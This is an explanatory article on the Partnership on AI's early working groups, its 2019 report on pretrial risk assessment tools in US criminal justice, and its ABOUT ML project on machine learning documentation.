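# The Partnership on AI's thematic pillars and early programs, 2018 to 2019

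## What the Partnership on AI was and how its working groups were set up

The Partnership on AI (PAI) is a nonprofit consortium in which technology companies, advocacy groups, universities and media organizations try to work out how people should build and use artificial intelligence (AI). Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft announced it on September 28, 2016, under the full name Partnership on Artificial Intelligence to Benefit People and Society. DeepMind, Google's London AI laboratory, also took part. The founders wanted to "advance public understanding" of AI and formulate best practices for the field (Parloff, 2016, *AI Partnership Launched by Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM, and Microsoft*). PAI also meant to serve as an open platform for discussion and encourage socially beneficial uses of AI, goals that the research institute Data & Society listed when it joined in May 2017.

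Apple formally joined in January 2017. At the same time, the board added six people from outside the founding companies. Business Insider listed them in *Apple has confirmed it is joining the Partnership on AI*: Dario Amodei, then of OpenAI; Subbarao Kambhampati of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence; Deirdre Mulligan of UC Berkeley; Carol Rose of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU); Eric Sears of the MacArthur Foundation; and the economist Jason Furman. Membership then grew in batches. By 2018, PAI had more than 70 member organizations, which it calls "Partners", in nine countries, according to Heer (2018), in *The Partnership on AI*. Jeffrey Heer, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, wrote as a participant because he represented the Association for Computing Machinery at PAI. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Mustafa Suleyman of DeepMind were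 the founding co-chairs, and a staff in San Francisco ran the organization day to day.

*PAI Announces New Institutional Board Directors* (November 2018) described PAI's board as evenly divided between for-profit and not-for-profit interests, with a seat for each founding company. The split was even only if OpenAI was counted as a nonprofit, as Heer did. But a little over a year later, PAI listed OpenAI among its industry Partners in the *PAI 2019 Annual Report* (2020).

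### The thematic pillars

PAI arranged its work under broad themes that it called thematic pillars. It described six of them in *About Us*:

- **Safety-Critical AI** covers fields such as healthcare and transportation, where AI tools supplement or replace human decisions and mistakes can cost lives.
- **Fair, Transparent, and Accountable AI** deals with hidden assumptions and biases in data, and with systems that can explain the reasons for their inferences.
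- **AI, Labor, and the Economy** concerns the effect of automation on jobs, and ways to share the gains widely without stifling competition.
- **Collaborations Between People and AI Systems** is about tools that help people perceive and decide, for instance a physician making a diagnosis. It includes ways to show users how confident a system is.
- **Social and Societal Influences of AI** takes in privacy, democracy, criminal justice and human rights, along with the risk that personalized information manipulates opinion.
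- **AI and Social Good** is for projects in areas like education, housing and public health, some of them quick and some of them "moonshots".

The divisions were loose. Criminal justice, for one, appears in PAI's descriptions of both the second pillar and the fifth.

Accounts from 2017 give seven pillars. Xconomy's *Partnership on AI Adds Corporate, NGO Members, Charts Initial Course* (2017) reported that number in May, and Data & Society's list from the same month includes "Special Initiatives", the one pillar missing from Heer's 2018 list of six. *Center Joins Partnership on AI*, from a university ethics center in California, still listed it in October. PAI therefore dropped a heading that had no subject of its own, rather than merging or abandoning a subject. Neither 2017 list defines "Special Initiatives", but the name suggests projects that cut across the other pillars, and the fellowship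 and paper prize that PAI was then planning would have fitted that description.

### From pillars to working groups

PAI's working groups were made up of people from Partner organizations who carried out projects under one pillar, led by two co-chairs and supported by PAI staff. At a two-day retreat in Chicago in the spring of 2017, the board decided to create groups that would research and formulate best practices, some by topic and some by industry sector. PAI announced the groups on May 16, 2017, along with plans for a fellowship for people at nonprofits, a best-paper award, and a series of "AI Grand Challenges" on long-term social problems. PAI had no executive director until October, when it appointed Terah Lyons, who had helped to lead the Obama White House's work on AI policy. It gave Lyons the job of setting priorities within each pillar and getting the groups started.

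The Partners first met as a body in Berlin in the week of October 23, 2017. Xconomy, in *Partnership on AI Taps Obama Administration Tech Adviser as Director*, called the meeting an inaugural workshop to determine research themes. Heer recalled wide-ranging discussions organized around the pillars, after which PAI surveyed its members. The board had already decided to have working groups, and the members chose three pillars to start with through the meeting and the surveys. Heer gives no figures from the surveys, so any explanation of why these three came first is a guess.

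PAI launched the three groups within about a month of one another.

| Working group | Launch in 2018 | Co-chair from a company | Co-chair from a nonprofit or university |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, Labor, and the Economy | New York, announced April 25 | Michael Chui, McKinsey Global Institute | Elonnai Hickok, Centre for Internet and Society (India) |
| Fair, Transparent, and Accountable AI | London, May 10 | Verity Harding, DeepMind | Edward Felten, Princeton University |
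| Safety-Critical AI | San Francisco, May 24 | Ashish Kapoor, Microsoft | Peter Eckersley, Electronic Frontier Foundation |

Each pair had one person from a company and one from outside industry, a smaller version of the board's design. Two of the three groups held their first meetings on company premises, one at DeepMind and the other at Microsoft.

The labor group began with people from more than 25 organizations, according to *“AI, Labor, and the Economy” Working Group launches in New York City* (2018). The fair, transparent and accountable AI (FTA) group was larger, with 70 representatives, and its goal was to create a practical toolkit for people who develop and deploy AI, according to *“Fair, Transparent, and Accountable AI” Working Group launches in London* (2018). *“Safety-Critical AI” Working Group launches in San Francisco* (2018) reports that the safety group considered a toolkit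 for engineers, an assessment of existing safety-critical systems, and a push for more open-source collaboration.

On August 1, 2018, PAI published a charter for each group. By then the three groups had over 150 participants, according to *Working Group Charters* (2018), which also credits the groups' members and leaders with writing the charters. *Agenda for Working Group kickoff*, from the FTA group's first day in London, suggests that the members who attended were revising drafts written by someone else. The formal program ran for four hours in the afternoon. Members had 45 minutes to discuss a draft charter and agree on a version for publication. The co-chairs then presented a draft project plan, and the members split up for 50 minutes to refine its deliverables, timeline and resource needs.

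The charters were broad. In *Safety-Critical AI*, the safety group began with who gets to define what "safe" means for a technology, how users or regulators should influence the values that developers build in, and whether measuring safety could itself push others to work on it. The possible products included best practices, risk models, datasets, benchmarks and contests, a range broad enough to cover the SafeLife benchmark of 2019. The charter listed almost all of these as things the group "could" or "may" deliver, and left the choice of projects for later.

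### The separate start of the media work

PAI's work on AI and the media belonged under the pillar on social and societal influences, which had no working group until the Partners' second annual meeting, in San Francisco in November 2018. There PAI added two groups to the original three, one for that pillar and one for collaborations between people and AI systems. PAI announced in *Building a Community of Practice* (2018) that the group on social and societal influences would start with AI and the media, including synthetic media (images, audio or video that software has generated or altered). AI and Social Good was now the only pillar without a group.

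PAI was inconsistent about what it called its media group. When it set up a Steering Committee on AI and Media Integrity in September 2019, it traced the committee to an "Expert Group" that it had launched the year before, co-chaired by Facebook and the human rights organization WITNESS. But in its account of a May 2019 media workshop in London, held with WITNESS and the BBC, PAI credited the "Social and Societal Influences of AI Working Group". The two names probably refer to the same people, or to a group and a smaller circle within it. The media work had a narrower subject than that of the other groups from the start, and it soon passed to a committee whose job was to oversee a deepfake detection contest.

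### Who chose, who paid and who spoke

PAI explained how it shared work with the groups in the preface to the labor group's first publication, the *AI, Labor, and the Economy Case Study Compendium*. PAI staff managed the groups' projects and gave them administrative help. PAI also provided money or direct research support where a project needed it. Members and co-chairs proposed and shaped the work, while PAI oversaw the selection of projects. By the time of its 2019 annual report, PAI was choosing projects based on their timeliness, what its Partners could contribute and their likely impact.

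PAI's funding came from dues paid by its for-profit Partners and from foundation grants and contributions. Revenue was $7.25 million in 2017 and $10.53 million in 2018, and PAI projected $8.14 million for 2019. Large technology companies therefore helped pay the staff that advocacy groups in the working groups relied on. In May 2017, Xconomy had already asked how much sway groups like the ACLU and Human Rights Watch would have on issues "that could conflict with the business interests" of the corporate members.

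PAI said that it makes its own determinations, to which Partners "collectively contribute, but never individually dictate". The sentence appears almost word for word in the compendium, the annual report and the overview of the April 2019 criminal justice report. This principle guards against one company trying to block a finding, but it helps less when several companies share an interest, as they often do on AI.

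Under a second rule, a PAI document represents the views of no single Partner. PAI attached a disclaimer saying so to the labor compendium, the criminal justice report, and even a response to the US standards agency NIST that its staff wrote alone. Some 30 to 40 Partner organizations made suggestions for the criminal justice report or wrote parts of it, and the rule allowed PAI to report in the introduction that contributors were nearly unanimous on one question and that its members openly disagreed on another. If every Partner had needed to sign, any of the more than 80 organizations could have blocked a document, and many had public positions or commercial interests to protect. PAI does not give this reasoning itself, but such a mixed membership probably could not have published much otherwise.

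The result was a consensus output, a document that reports what many Partners could accept but does not bind them. A company could contribute to a set of recommendations and take some credit for them without having to follow them. It was also somewhat unclear whose consensus the document represented. PAI presented the criminal justice report as an attempt to convey the "widely held views of the artificial intelligence research community as a whole", which is a large claim given that about half the membership, at most, contributed to the text.

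### The FTA group's first four projects

The FTA group is the clearest example of what a working group expected to do, since Heer was a member and described its plans soon after they were made. The group met in London in May 2018 and at Princeton in August. Its charter committed it to study how standards and best practices could keep AI systems from undermining fairness, due process, civil liberties or human rights. Four projects came out of the London meeting.

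For the "Papers" project, the members planned to write three educational primers, one each on fairness, transparency and accountability. They wanted the primers to go beyond definitions and give readers at Partner organizations a structure for thinking about these problems in their organization's own work. For "Case Studies", they planned to collect examples of how people had dealt with such concerns in practice and develop a framework for analyzing them.

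"Grand Challenges" took up an idea from the board's Chicago retreat. The group would set up contests on fairness and accountability, or endorse ones that others were already running. The fourth project, "Diverse Voices", concerned people who are affected by AI but seldom have a say in technology policy. Its members planned to engage directly with under-represented communities and to produce guidance on outreach, because many companies wanted to deploy AI ethically but were unsure how.

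Three of the four were meant at least partly for the Partners, as material to learn from or advice to apply. None called for a judgment on a particular use of AI, and none was about criminal justice. That subject came up when California passed Senate Bill 10, which would bring risk assessment tools into decisions about whom to detain before trial.

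## The April 2019 report on risk assessment tools in criminal justice

Soon after an arrest in the United States, a judge or court commissioner decides whether the person may go home to await trial, must pay bail first, or must stay in jail. A pretrial risk assessment tool gives the judge a statistical estimate of what the person would do if released. Its developers use records of past defendants to measure how age, criminal history or answers to a questionnaire correlated with an outcome, usually a missed court date or a new arrest. They turn those correlations into a formula for a score, and often group the scores into brackets such as "low", "medium" and "high".

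The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a widely used example. The philanthropic foundation Arnold Ventures paid for its development, and dozens of US jurisdictions give it to judges, according to *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026). Its nine inputs are age and eight facts about criminal history. It produces two scores from 1 to 6, one for failing to appear in court and one for new criminal activity, and a yes-or-no flag for new violent crime. A second formula, which each jurisdiction adapts to its circumstances and values, converts these results into a recommendation on release, bail and supervision. The PSA is much simpler than a neural network, but PAI counted such tools as AI because it preferred a definition that includes any automation of human analysis and decision-making.

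### The laws that prompted the report

California's Senate Bill 10 (S.B. 10), which passed in 2018, was meant to replace cash bail with risk assessment. According to the Electronic Frontier Foundation's (EFF) comments on the law's draft rules, every county would have had to class each arrested person as a low, medium or high risk of missing court or committing a crime that endangers the public. The law divided supporters of bail reform. Human Rights Watch (2018), a PAI member, opposed it because it gave judges too much unchecked discretion and relied on scores to decide who was eligible for jail. Several of the bill's original co-sponsors had also turned against it.

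The federal First Step Act, also from 2018, dealt with people already in prison. It required the Attorney General to review existing tools and, by July 2019, release a new system for sorting federal prisoners by their risk of committing another crime. Legislatures were now requiring the use of these tools, which had previously been mostly the courts' choice.

PAI first took up S.B. 10 in a statement to the Judicial Council of California, which makes policy for the state's courts. The statement was probably a response to *Criminal Procedure* (2018), in which the council invited comments on two draft rules by December 14, 2018. PAI then widened the project to the whole country and published the *Report on Algorithmic Risk Assessment Tools in the U.S. Criminal Justice System* on April 26, 2019. Staff and contributing Partners wrote it, with particularly extensive input from the FTA working group.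 VentureBeat described it as PAI's first research report. Alice Xiang, a research scientist at PAI, told VentureBeat that PAI had chosen criminal justice deliberately, because questions of bias matter most when a government is deciding on someone's liberty.

### The ten requirements

PAI listed ten minimum requirements that jurisdictions should meet before they use the tools any further.

| Heading | Requirements |
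|---|---|
| Accuracy, validity and bias | 1. Training data must measure the intended outcome. 2. Developers must measure and reduce bias in the model. 3. A tool must not mix several predictions in one score. |
| Human-computer interface | 4. Users must be able to interpret predictions easily. 5. Tools should give confidence estimates. 6. Users must attend training on what the tools are and where they fail. |
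| Governance, transparency and accountability | 7. Policymakers must make sure that the tools reflect public policy goals. 8. Designs and training data must be open to outside research and criticism. 9. Tools must keep records that let defendants contest a score. 10. Jurisdictions must evaluate, monitor and audit the tools after deployment. |

The report's list of requirements includes no numbers, such as a maximum level of bias or how often audits should take place. PAI later told NIST, the US standards agency, that the requirements were a roadmap of areas that needed standards, and that policymakers and experts would have to write those standards together.

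The first requirement is the hardest to meet. Most tools are supposed to estimate danger to the public, but nobody has a record of who committed crimes. Developers use arrests instead, which also depend on where police patrol and whom they stop. PAI contrasted bank robbery with marijuana possession. Banks report nearly all robberies, so police figures are close to the true number. Police arrest Black Americans for marijuana possession much more often than white Americans, although the two groups use the drug at similar rates. A model trained on marijuana arrests will therefore partly predict police behavior.

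PAI suggested reweighting the arrest data with sources that do not come from the police, such as the National Crime Victimization Survey, which asks victims about offenders they saw. Researchers would also need an accepted way to check that the reweighting had worked. PAI knew of no tool built with such methods, and some of its experts opposed the tools altogether because they doubted that anyone could collect enough data. PAI acknowledged in a footnote that, for some crimes in some places, surveys imply that offending differs between groups about as much as arrests do. The correction might be small in those cases, but PAI still wanted developers to make it openly.

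Missed court dates raise a similar problem. Someone who misses court because of a family emergency or a bus that never came looks the same in the data as someone who has fled. The third requirement is therefore that tools predict different risks separately. Many pretrial tools gave one score for the risk that a person would either miss court or be rearrested, so a judge who saw a high score could not tell which risk it referred to. The two have different causes and call for different responses. Needing childcare makes a missed court date more likely but has little to do with crime, and a text message reminder or a ride to court may get the person there without jail. Many jurisdictions also allow only one of the two risks as grounds for detention, so a combined score could lead a judge to detain someone unlawfully. The PSA scores the risks separately, but the local formula then combines them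 into a single recommendation.

The requirement for confidence estimates concerns how far a judge can rely on a score. If a tool gives a defendant a 60% chance of reoffending, the developers may have enough data to place the chance between 55% and 65%, or only between 30% and 90%, and a judge should treat the two cases very differently. PAI pointed to bootstrapping as one way to estimate the range. Developers draw many new samples from the training records, make a prediction from each, and measure how much the predictions vary. Bootstrapping cannot correct for arrests being a poor measure of crime, because every sample comes from the same records.

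Judges can also misread the risk levels. On a five-level scale, people naturally take the top level to mean a risk of 80% to 100%, but PAI cited a study of one such tool in which only 35% of defendants at the top level had missed court or been rearrested before trial.

### Why two measures of fairness conflict

Under the second requirement, PAI discussed two common tests of whether a score is fair to different racial groups. The first, calibration within groups, requires a given score to mean the same chance of rearrest in every group. The second requires false positive rates to be about equal across groups, meaning that among people with no later arrest, the tool had scored about the same share of each group as high risk.

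A tool can pass the first test and fail the second. In a hypothetical example, each group has 100 people, a "high" rating means a 60% chance of rearrest, and a "low" rating means a 20% chance.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Scored high | 50 people: 30 with a new arrest, 20 without | 20 people: 12 with a new arrest, 8 without |
| Scored low | 50 people: 10 with a new arrest, 40 without | 80 people: 16 with a new arrest, 64 without |
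| Total without a new arrest | 60 | 72 |
| False positive rate | 20 of 60 (33%) | 8 of 72 (11%) |

The scores are perfectly calibrated in both groups. Yet among people who would not be rearrested, members of group A are three times as likely as members of group B to get a high score. The gap arises because the overall rearrest rate is 40% in group A and 28% in group B.

Developers could close the gap by moving about 33 of the 50 people rated "high" in group A, chosen at random, to "low". This would bring the group's false positive rate down to 11%. But those people would still have a 60% chance of rearrest, so the rearrest rate among low scorers in group A would rise to about 36%, compared with 20% in group B, and the tool would fail the calibration test.

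The conflict between calibration and equal false positive rates was the core of the dispute over COMPAS, a commercial tool that the news organization ProPublica investigated in 2016. COMPAS was calibrated within groups but had unequal false positive rates for Black and white defendants. PAI did not choose between the tests, and noted that statisticians dispute whether false positive rates are the right measure. It advised against any tool that does extremely badly on either test, and suggested running several corrections and comparing the results. The conflict also makes the problem with arrest data worse. If police arrest members of group A more readily for the same conduct, part of the 40% reflects policing rather than conduct, and a tool can be well calibrated to arrests while overstating how dangerous the group is.

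### Baselines and verdicts

Whether a tool is acceptable depends on what it is compared with, and PAI set out four baselines. Policymakers could ask whether the tool is absolutely fair, a standard no institution is likely to meet, or, more modestly, whether it is as fair as the available data allow. They could also compare it with existing judges and procedures, or with other reforms that might reduce detention at lower cost or with less risk to civil rights.

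Many experts compare risk assessment tools with existing practice, and PAI accepted this approach for officials legally required to buy a tool. But in all of PAI's discussions, participants widely considered it more fundamentally correct to compare the tools with other reforms, and PAI urged legislatures and courts to do so whenever they could. The choice matters greatly because a tool that is slightly better than a biased cash bail system passes when compared with existing practice, but may still fail when compared with a rule that police issue citations for minor offenses instead of making arrests. That rule was part of a Human Rights Watch proposal that PAI quoted.

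PAI did not believe that any existing tool would meet properly set standards on all ten requirements. It also held that no one should be detained on the basis of a score without a timely individual hearing, although using scores to release more people automatically "might be reasonable". The press release, *Artificial Intelligence Research and Ethics Community Calls for Standards in Criminal Justice* (2019), gave policymakers the choice of avoiding the tools altogether for decisions to incarcerate or finding ways to meet the requirements. Peter Eckersley, then PAI's research director, told KQED that the tools were "extremely approximate, extremely inaccurate".

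PAI reached its first conclusion, that no tool met all ten requirements, without evaluating each tool individually. It acknowledged that too little information was public about most tools to check them against every requirement. The conclusion is still plausible because PAI knew of no tool with properly reweighted data, and lacking that was enough for a tool to fail.

Contributors were most united on the second verdict, which they supported almost unanimously. It opposed a practice that S.B. 10 might introduce but that was not yet common. RAND's *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment Instruments More Often?* reports that the vast majority of jurisdictions with these tools give the recommendations to judges only as advice.

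They did not agree on whether a better tool could ever justify detaining someone without a hearing. Some thought that more data and better methods might be enough. Others objected in principle to jailing a person because of what similar people had done, however accurate the prediction. Eckersley later described the disagreement more broadly on a personal website, writing that the group had reached consensus on the requirements but not on whether using such systems would ever be appropriate.

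### Ochigame's criticism

Rodrigo Ochigame had seen the project from inside a PAI member organization, the MIT Media Lab, as a graduate student researcher in an AI ethics group under the lab's director, Joichi Ito. In *The Invention of “Ethical AI”*, published in The Intercept in December 2019, Ochigame argued that technology companies promoted voluntary ethics to avoid legal restrictions, and used PAI as an example.

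The evidence concerned the 2018 statement to the Judicial Council, not the April 2019 report. In November 2018, PAI staff asked academic members to contribute to the statement, writing that they saw "room to impact this legislation". Ochigame and three colleagues objected in December. Their research had led them to oppose the tools outright, and one colleague complained that the draft would "validate" risk assessment by treating its problems as technical ones that better datasets could solve. Another wrote that groups like the ACLU and MIT lent PAI legitimacy while no nonprofit had any power in it. In response, staff added to the final version that many experts thought no one could justly be detained on a score alone, without an individual hearing. Ochigame called this a "meek concession" and said it was easy to make because none of the major companies in PAI sold pretrial tools.

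Ito privately agreed with part of this. "They water down stuff we try to say," he wrote about PAI to a hedge fund manager, referring to the lab's efforts to stop the use of algorithms such as pretrial risk scores. Ochigame and colleagues urged Ito to leave PAI. The Media Lab stayed, but another Partner, the digital rights group Access Now, later resigned.

The 2019 report clearly grew out of the statement. Its press release repeats the sentence about individual hearings almost word for word, along with the statement's list of topics. But the charge that PAI treated the issue as purely technical fits the report less well. PAI called the use of group data to judge individuals a fundamental philosophical and legal question, preferred comparing the tools with other reforms, and gave jurisdictions the option to stop using them in detention decisions. It also reported its members' worry that officials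 would set standards that were easy to meet. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a research and advocacy group, had joined several civil rights organizations in filing much sharper objections to the S.B. 10 rules, in *Comments to California Judicial Council on S.B. 10 and Pretrial Risk Information*. Koepke nonetheless praised the report in PAI's press release and added that no US jurisdiction was close to meeting the ten requirements.

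Other parts of the criticism hold up better. The ten items appear under the title "Minimum Requirements for the Responsible Deployment" of the tools, which implies that responsible deployment is possible, though contributors disagreed about that. Because PAI published only what most could accept, outright opposition to the tools appears as the view of some members and never as a recommendation. This is an honest way to report a disagreement, but it is also what Ito meant by watering down. Human Rights Watch and EFF still went further under their own names.

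Arnold Ventures' response is a practical test of whether the report legitimized the tools. Four days after publication, its *Statement of Support for Partnership on AI’s Risk Assessment Recommendations* (2019) welcomed the report and agreed with its "list of principles". The statement also defended the PSA, pointing out that Arnold Ventures had published the tool's factors and formula, funded research and stressed training. It did not mention PAI's view that no existing tool would meet proper standards. The PSA meets some of the report's requirements, notably separate scores and an open formula. But it predicts arrests, and the printout for judges that Imai and colleagues describe lists scores, inputs and a recommendation without any error range. The funder of a leading tool could endorse the requirements without withdrawing the tool, which is roughly what Ochigame's colleagues had feared.

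The point about commercial interests is also sound. Amazon and Microsoft sold facial recognition, not pretrial scores, so a severe report on pretrial scores did little harm to their business. The report is therefore little evidence of how PAI would treat a product that its largest members sold.

### What happened to the laws and the tools

S.B. 10 never took effect. The bail bond industry funded a referendum that put the law on hold, and California's voters rejected the law in November 2020 by voting down Proposition 25. The industry wanted to keep cash bail, which PAI had not defended.

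Risk assessment remained in use in California anyway. Another law, SB 36, passed on October 8, 2019, according to the legislative record of *Pretrial release*. The Judicial Council's *Pretrial Release* explains that the law requires pretrial agencies to validate their tools at least every three years and the council to publish yearly reports on outcomes and possible bias. These duties resemble PAI's requirements on openness and auditing, but no known source traces SB 36, or any other change in policy, to PAI's report. The council's *Senate Floor Alert* (2025) still defended the tools, opposing a bill on automated decisions partly because it would take away the courts' option to use them.

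There is now much better evidence on whether the tools help judges. In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers ran a randomized trial from mid-2017 to the end of 2019 in which court commissioners saw the PSA in half of the hearings. Danser, Greiner and colleagues (2024) reported in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* that the commissioners moved modestly toward its recommendations. For example, among people with a score of 5 for new criminal activity, release without payment fell from 58% to 45%. But new criminal activity was almost the same in both halves, at 28% with the tool and 27% without, and missed court dates, days in jail and racial fairness did not change significantly. The researchers' best guesses were that the PSA separated high from low risks poorly, and that bail itself changed the behavior of only about 5% of people.

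*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analyzed interim data on 1,891 first arrests from the same trial. It counted a decision as wrong if it imposed cash bail on someone who would have stayed out of trouble, or released someone who would not have. The PSA did not significantly reduce these errors. Automatically following its recommendations would have produced more errors, mainly through unnecessary bail.

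In Utah, the same tool had the opposite effect. Judges there made the first decision from paper files, without a live hearing, and were generally harsher than the PSA. In a trial with 9,855 cases, partly funded by Arnold Ventures, Imai and colleagues found that judges released about 24% of people without bail when they saw the PSA and 18% when they did not. Whether this was an improvement depends on how one weighs the harm of unnecessary bail against the harm of new crimes, and for many weightings the results did not clearly favor either showing judges the PSA or withholding it. The two trials suggest that the PSA's effect depends on how strict the local judges already are.

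The effects of risk assessment tools may also fade. Sloan, Naufal and Caspers (2025), in *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes*, studied a large Texas county that introduced risk assessment overnight. Pretrial detention fell by 8.5%, but the drop did not last beyond two months.

The best case for the tools comes from studies of what would happen if judges followed them. *Man and machine* (2026), a review, describes research from 2018 in which judges released defendants with a 75% predicted risk almost as often as those with a 48% risk, an inconsistency that an algorithm would avoid. It also reports a tentative simulation for Virginia in which following a sentencing tool's advice would have reduced incarceration and slightly increased reoffending. These results conflict with the Wisconsin finding on automatic use, perhaps because the algorithms and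 judges differed. All of this research compares the tools with existing judges, rather than with reforms such as court reminders or fewer arrests for minor offenses, which was the comparison PAI preferred.

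## ABOUT ML and the effort to standardize documentation of machine learning

The criminal justice report called for open designs and data, but only for risk assessment tools. On April 25, 2019, the day before that report came out, PAI launched ABOUT ML, a project on the same problem in machine learning generally. Machine learning software learns patterns from data instead of following rules that programmers write.

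A bank that buys such software, or a customer it turns down, often cannot learn what data the developers trained it on, what they tested it for, or where it fails. Outsiders tend to discover the failures after release. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of Joy Buolamwini, an MIT graduate student who found that commercial face recognition systems did not detect her face. She and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru then tested three commercial products that guess a person's gender from a photo. The products were nearly perfect for lighter-skinned men but had error rates as high as 33% for darker-skinned women.

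### Three templates from 2018

Three groups of researchers, mostly at large companies, proposed remedies in 2018. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) adapted a practice from electronics, where every component comes with a sheet listing its test results and recommended uses. The proposed datasheet has more than fifty questions, which follow the life of a dataset: why it was created, what it contains, how the data were collected and cleaned, what it should and should not be used for, and who distributes and maintains it. Gebru and colleagues tested the questions with product teams at two large technology companies. The teams tended to avoid questions about law and ethics when these had their own section, so the final version spreads them across the other sections.

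*FactSheets* (Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues, 2018) proposed a document for a complete AI service, which may combine several models. It covers the whole service because a system made of safe components can still be unsafe. IBM's FactSheet describes a service's purpose, performance, safety, security and origins. It is modeled on the supplier's declaration of conformity, in which a manufacturer vouches for a product based on its own tests, often without a legal duty to do so.

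Model cards, developed mainly at Google, are one- or two-page documents that each describe a single trained model. Their nine sections cover the model's basic details, intended use, factors that affect performance, metrics, test data, training data, results, ethical considerations, and caveats. Developers should also list uses that are out of scope. The results section is the most demanding because developers should report performance for separate groups of people and for combinations of groups. A model can perform well on average for women and for Black people, yet badly for Black women. Mitchell and colleagues asked for less detail about training data than about test data because they expected that developers could not always disclose it.

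Suppose a company sells banks a model that screens personal loan applications. The invented answers below show what the three documents might contain.

| Document | Topic | Possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | Contents | 40,000 personal loans that one bank made from 2012 to 2016, each marked "repaid" or "defaulted" |
| Datasheet | Representativeness | The data leave out everyone whom the bank turned down |
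| Datasheet | Consent | Borrowers agreed to a credit check, but nobody asked them about training a model |
| Model card | Intended use | Helping loan officers to rank applications for personal loans |
| Model card | Out-of-scope uses | Mortgages, business loans, and rejections without human review |
| Model card | Results by group | Among borrowers who repaid, the model rated 12% as bad risks: 10% of men and 14% of women, including 21% of women under 25 |
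| FactSheet | The whole service | Besides running the model, the service checks identities and sends incomplete applications to staff |
| FactSheet | Safety and security | The supplier tested the service on loans from a recession and on applications with false incomes |

The documents are more useful together. The 12% error rate on the model card applies only to people who got loans, since nobody knows which of the rejected applicants would have repaid. The rate among all applicants could be quite different, and a buyer would need the datasheet to see why. But the supplier provides all of this information. Gebru and colleagues wrote that a datasheet does not verify what a dataset contains, and Arnold and colleagues wanted standard tests so that suppliers could not pick flattering ones.

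Documentation also takes time. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) includes full datasheets for three popular datasets, among them German Credit, a set of borrower records, and the data from the COMPAS dispute. It used a much shorter "data brief" for each of the many other datasets in its survey because full datasheets were too much work.

### How the idea came to PAI

According to PAI's *ABOUT ML Origin Story*, Hanna Wallach of Microsoft, who co-wrote the datasheets proposal, and Margaret Mitchell of Google suggested around 2018 that PAI continue the work. Francesca Rossi and Kush Varshney of IBM also approached PAI about documentation, and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft saw a need to unite the various templates in one program. Jingying Yang of PAI's staff was the first program lead. Alice Xiang edited the first draft with Deborah Raji, a PAI fellow who had co-written the model cards proposal.

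ABOUT ML is a better test of PAI's influence on its members than the criminal justice report was, because all of the largest Partners built machine learning systems and none sold pretrial scores. Researchers at these companies had asked for the project, so PAI started with supporters inside the organizations whose practices it wanted to change.

### Drafts, comments and panels

PAI copied the process that bodies such as the World Wide Web Consortium use to write internet standards, which is to publish a draft, take comments, revise it and repeat. In its 2019 launch announcement, PAI promised to call a recommendation a best practice only when it had "a large body of evidence" that the recommendation worked.

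ABOUT ML stands for *Annotation and Benchmarking on Understanding and Transparency of Machine learning Lifecycles*, which was also the title of the first draft, v0. PAI described the 2019 draft as phase 1 of eight, a summary of research that offered common themes "rather than a rigid list of requirements". Anyone could propose changes until September 14. A Steering Committee of about 30 people from Partner organizations would then weigh the comments and approve new versions by "rough consensus", which does not require unanimity. PAI lists advisers to the project from Apple, Facebook, Google and Samsung, as well as EFF, PolicyLink and Data & Society. In the later phases, PAI planned to study what companies already did, run trials in organizations, revise the advice based on the results, and promote whatever worked as an industry norm.

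Before each major release, PAI also wanted comments from people whom technology companies seldom consult, so it used Diverse Voices, a method of the Tech Policy Lab at the University of Washington. The lab held three panels in Seattle in 2019. One was for people who buy computer systems for their organizations, who have an obvious use for documentation but are hardly a community that has been shut out of technology. The invitation, which PAI reprinted in *Diverse Voices Process and Artifacts*, offered $200 for reading the draft, discussing it for two hours and reviewing a revised version. Organizers asked the panelists what was wrong with the document and what they wished it included.

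PAI acknowledged the panels' limits. *Methods for Inclusion* (Park and Yang, 2020) says that such panels bring up harms and uses that developers had not considered, but cannot guarantee that the final product will reflect the panelists' advice, because the team asking for advice has more power than the people giving it.

### Why the process mattered as well as the document

In *ABOUT ML*, Raji and Yang (2019) explained why PAI chose documentation. Organizations already agreed on transparency in principle, and 47 of the 50 statements of AI principles in one collection mentioned it. But organizations lacked a way to turn the principle into engineering work. Documentation was simpler and cheaper than many technical remedies for unfairness, and teams could fit it into their existing work.

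Raji and Yang treated documentation as both a document and a process, because writing the document makes people think about risks at each step. If the loan company reads the datasheet questions before it collects data, it may notice that rejected applicants are missing. It could then ask the bank to approve a small random group of them and see how many repay. If it answers the same question after training, it can only warn buyers about the gap. A written purpose also lets a team check later decisions against it, and lets employees see what they are contributing to and object. *Understanding Implementation Challenges in Machine Learning Documentation* (Chang and Custis, 2022) offers some evidence for this effect, citing research by Boyd in which datasheets helped engineers recognize ethical problems in training data.

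Raji and Yang also observed that the earlier work seldom included civil rights groups or governments, and that nobody had recorded what people affected by these systems wanted to know. Most corporate contributions came from large multinationals, whose methods might not suit a small firm.

### The later versions and the trials

Raji and Yang expected version 1 at the beginning of 2020, but PAI released it in mid-2021. In the *ABOUT ML Reference Document*, PAI placed the project in phase 2, the study of current practice. The document suggested sections for describing datasets and models. Its appendix compiled the questions from six earlier templates, including the original three. PAI had not settled on one standard set of questions and acknowledged in the *Project Overview* that there was still no consensus on which practices worked best.

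Version 1 also put the project's goals in order. Companies would first produce documents for internal use, then work out with outsiders what to publish, and finally spread the practice across the industry. PAI reasoned that companies needed the tools and routines before they could publish reliably. This order was sensible, but it delayed solving the problem the project had set out to solve, since a rejected loan applicant gains little from a document that only the bank's supplier can read.

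The first trial, in 2022, was with an Irish startup whose product collected drug safety information from medical journals. According to *Improving Documentation in Practice*, the startup had already followed PAI's guidance "meticulously" but was still unsure what it was documenting, why, and for whom. PAI held workshops every two weeks, and the staff kept weekly diaries and filled in three surveys. Bruno Ohana, the startup's chief technology officer, said afterward that its documents were becoming "more targeted and more relevant".

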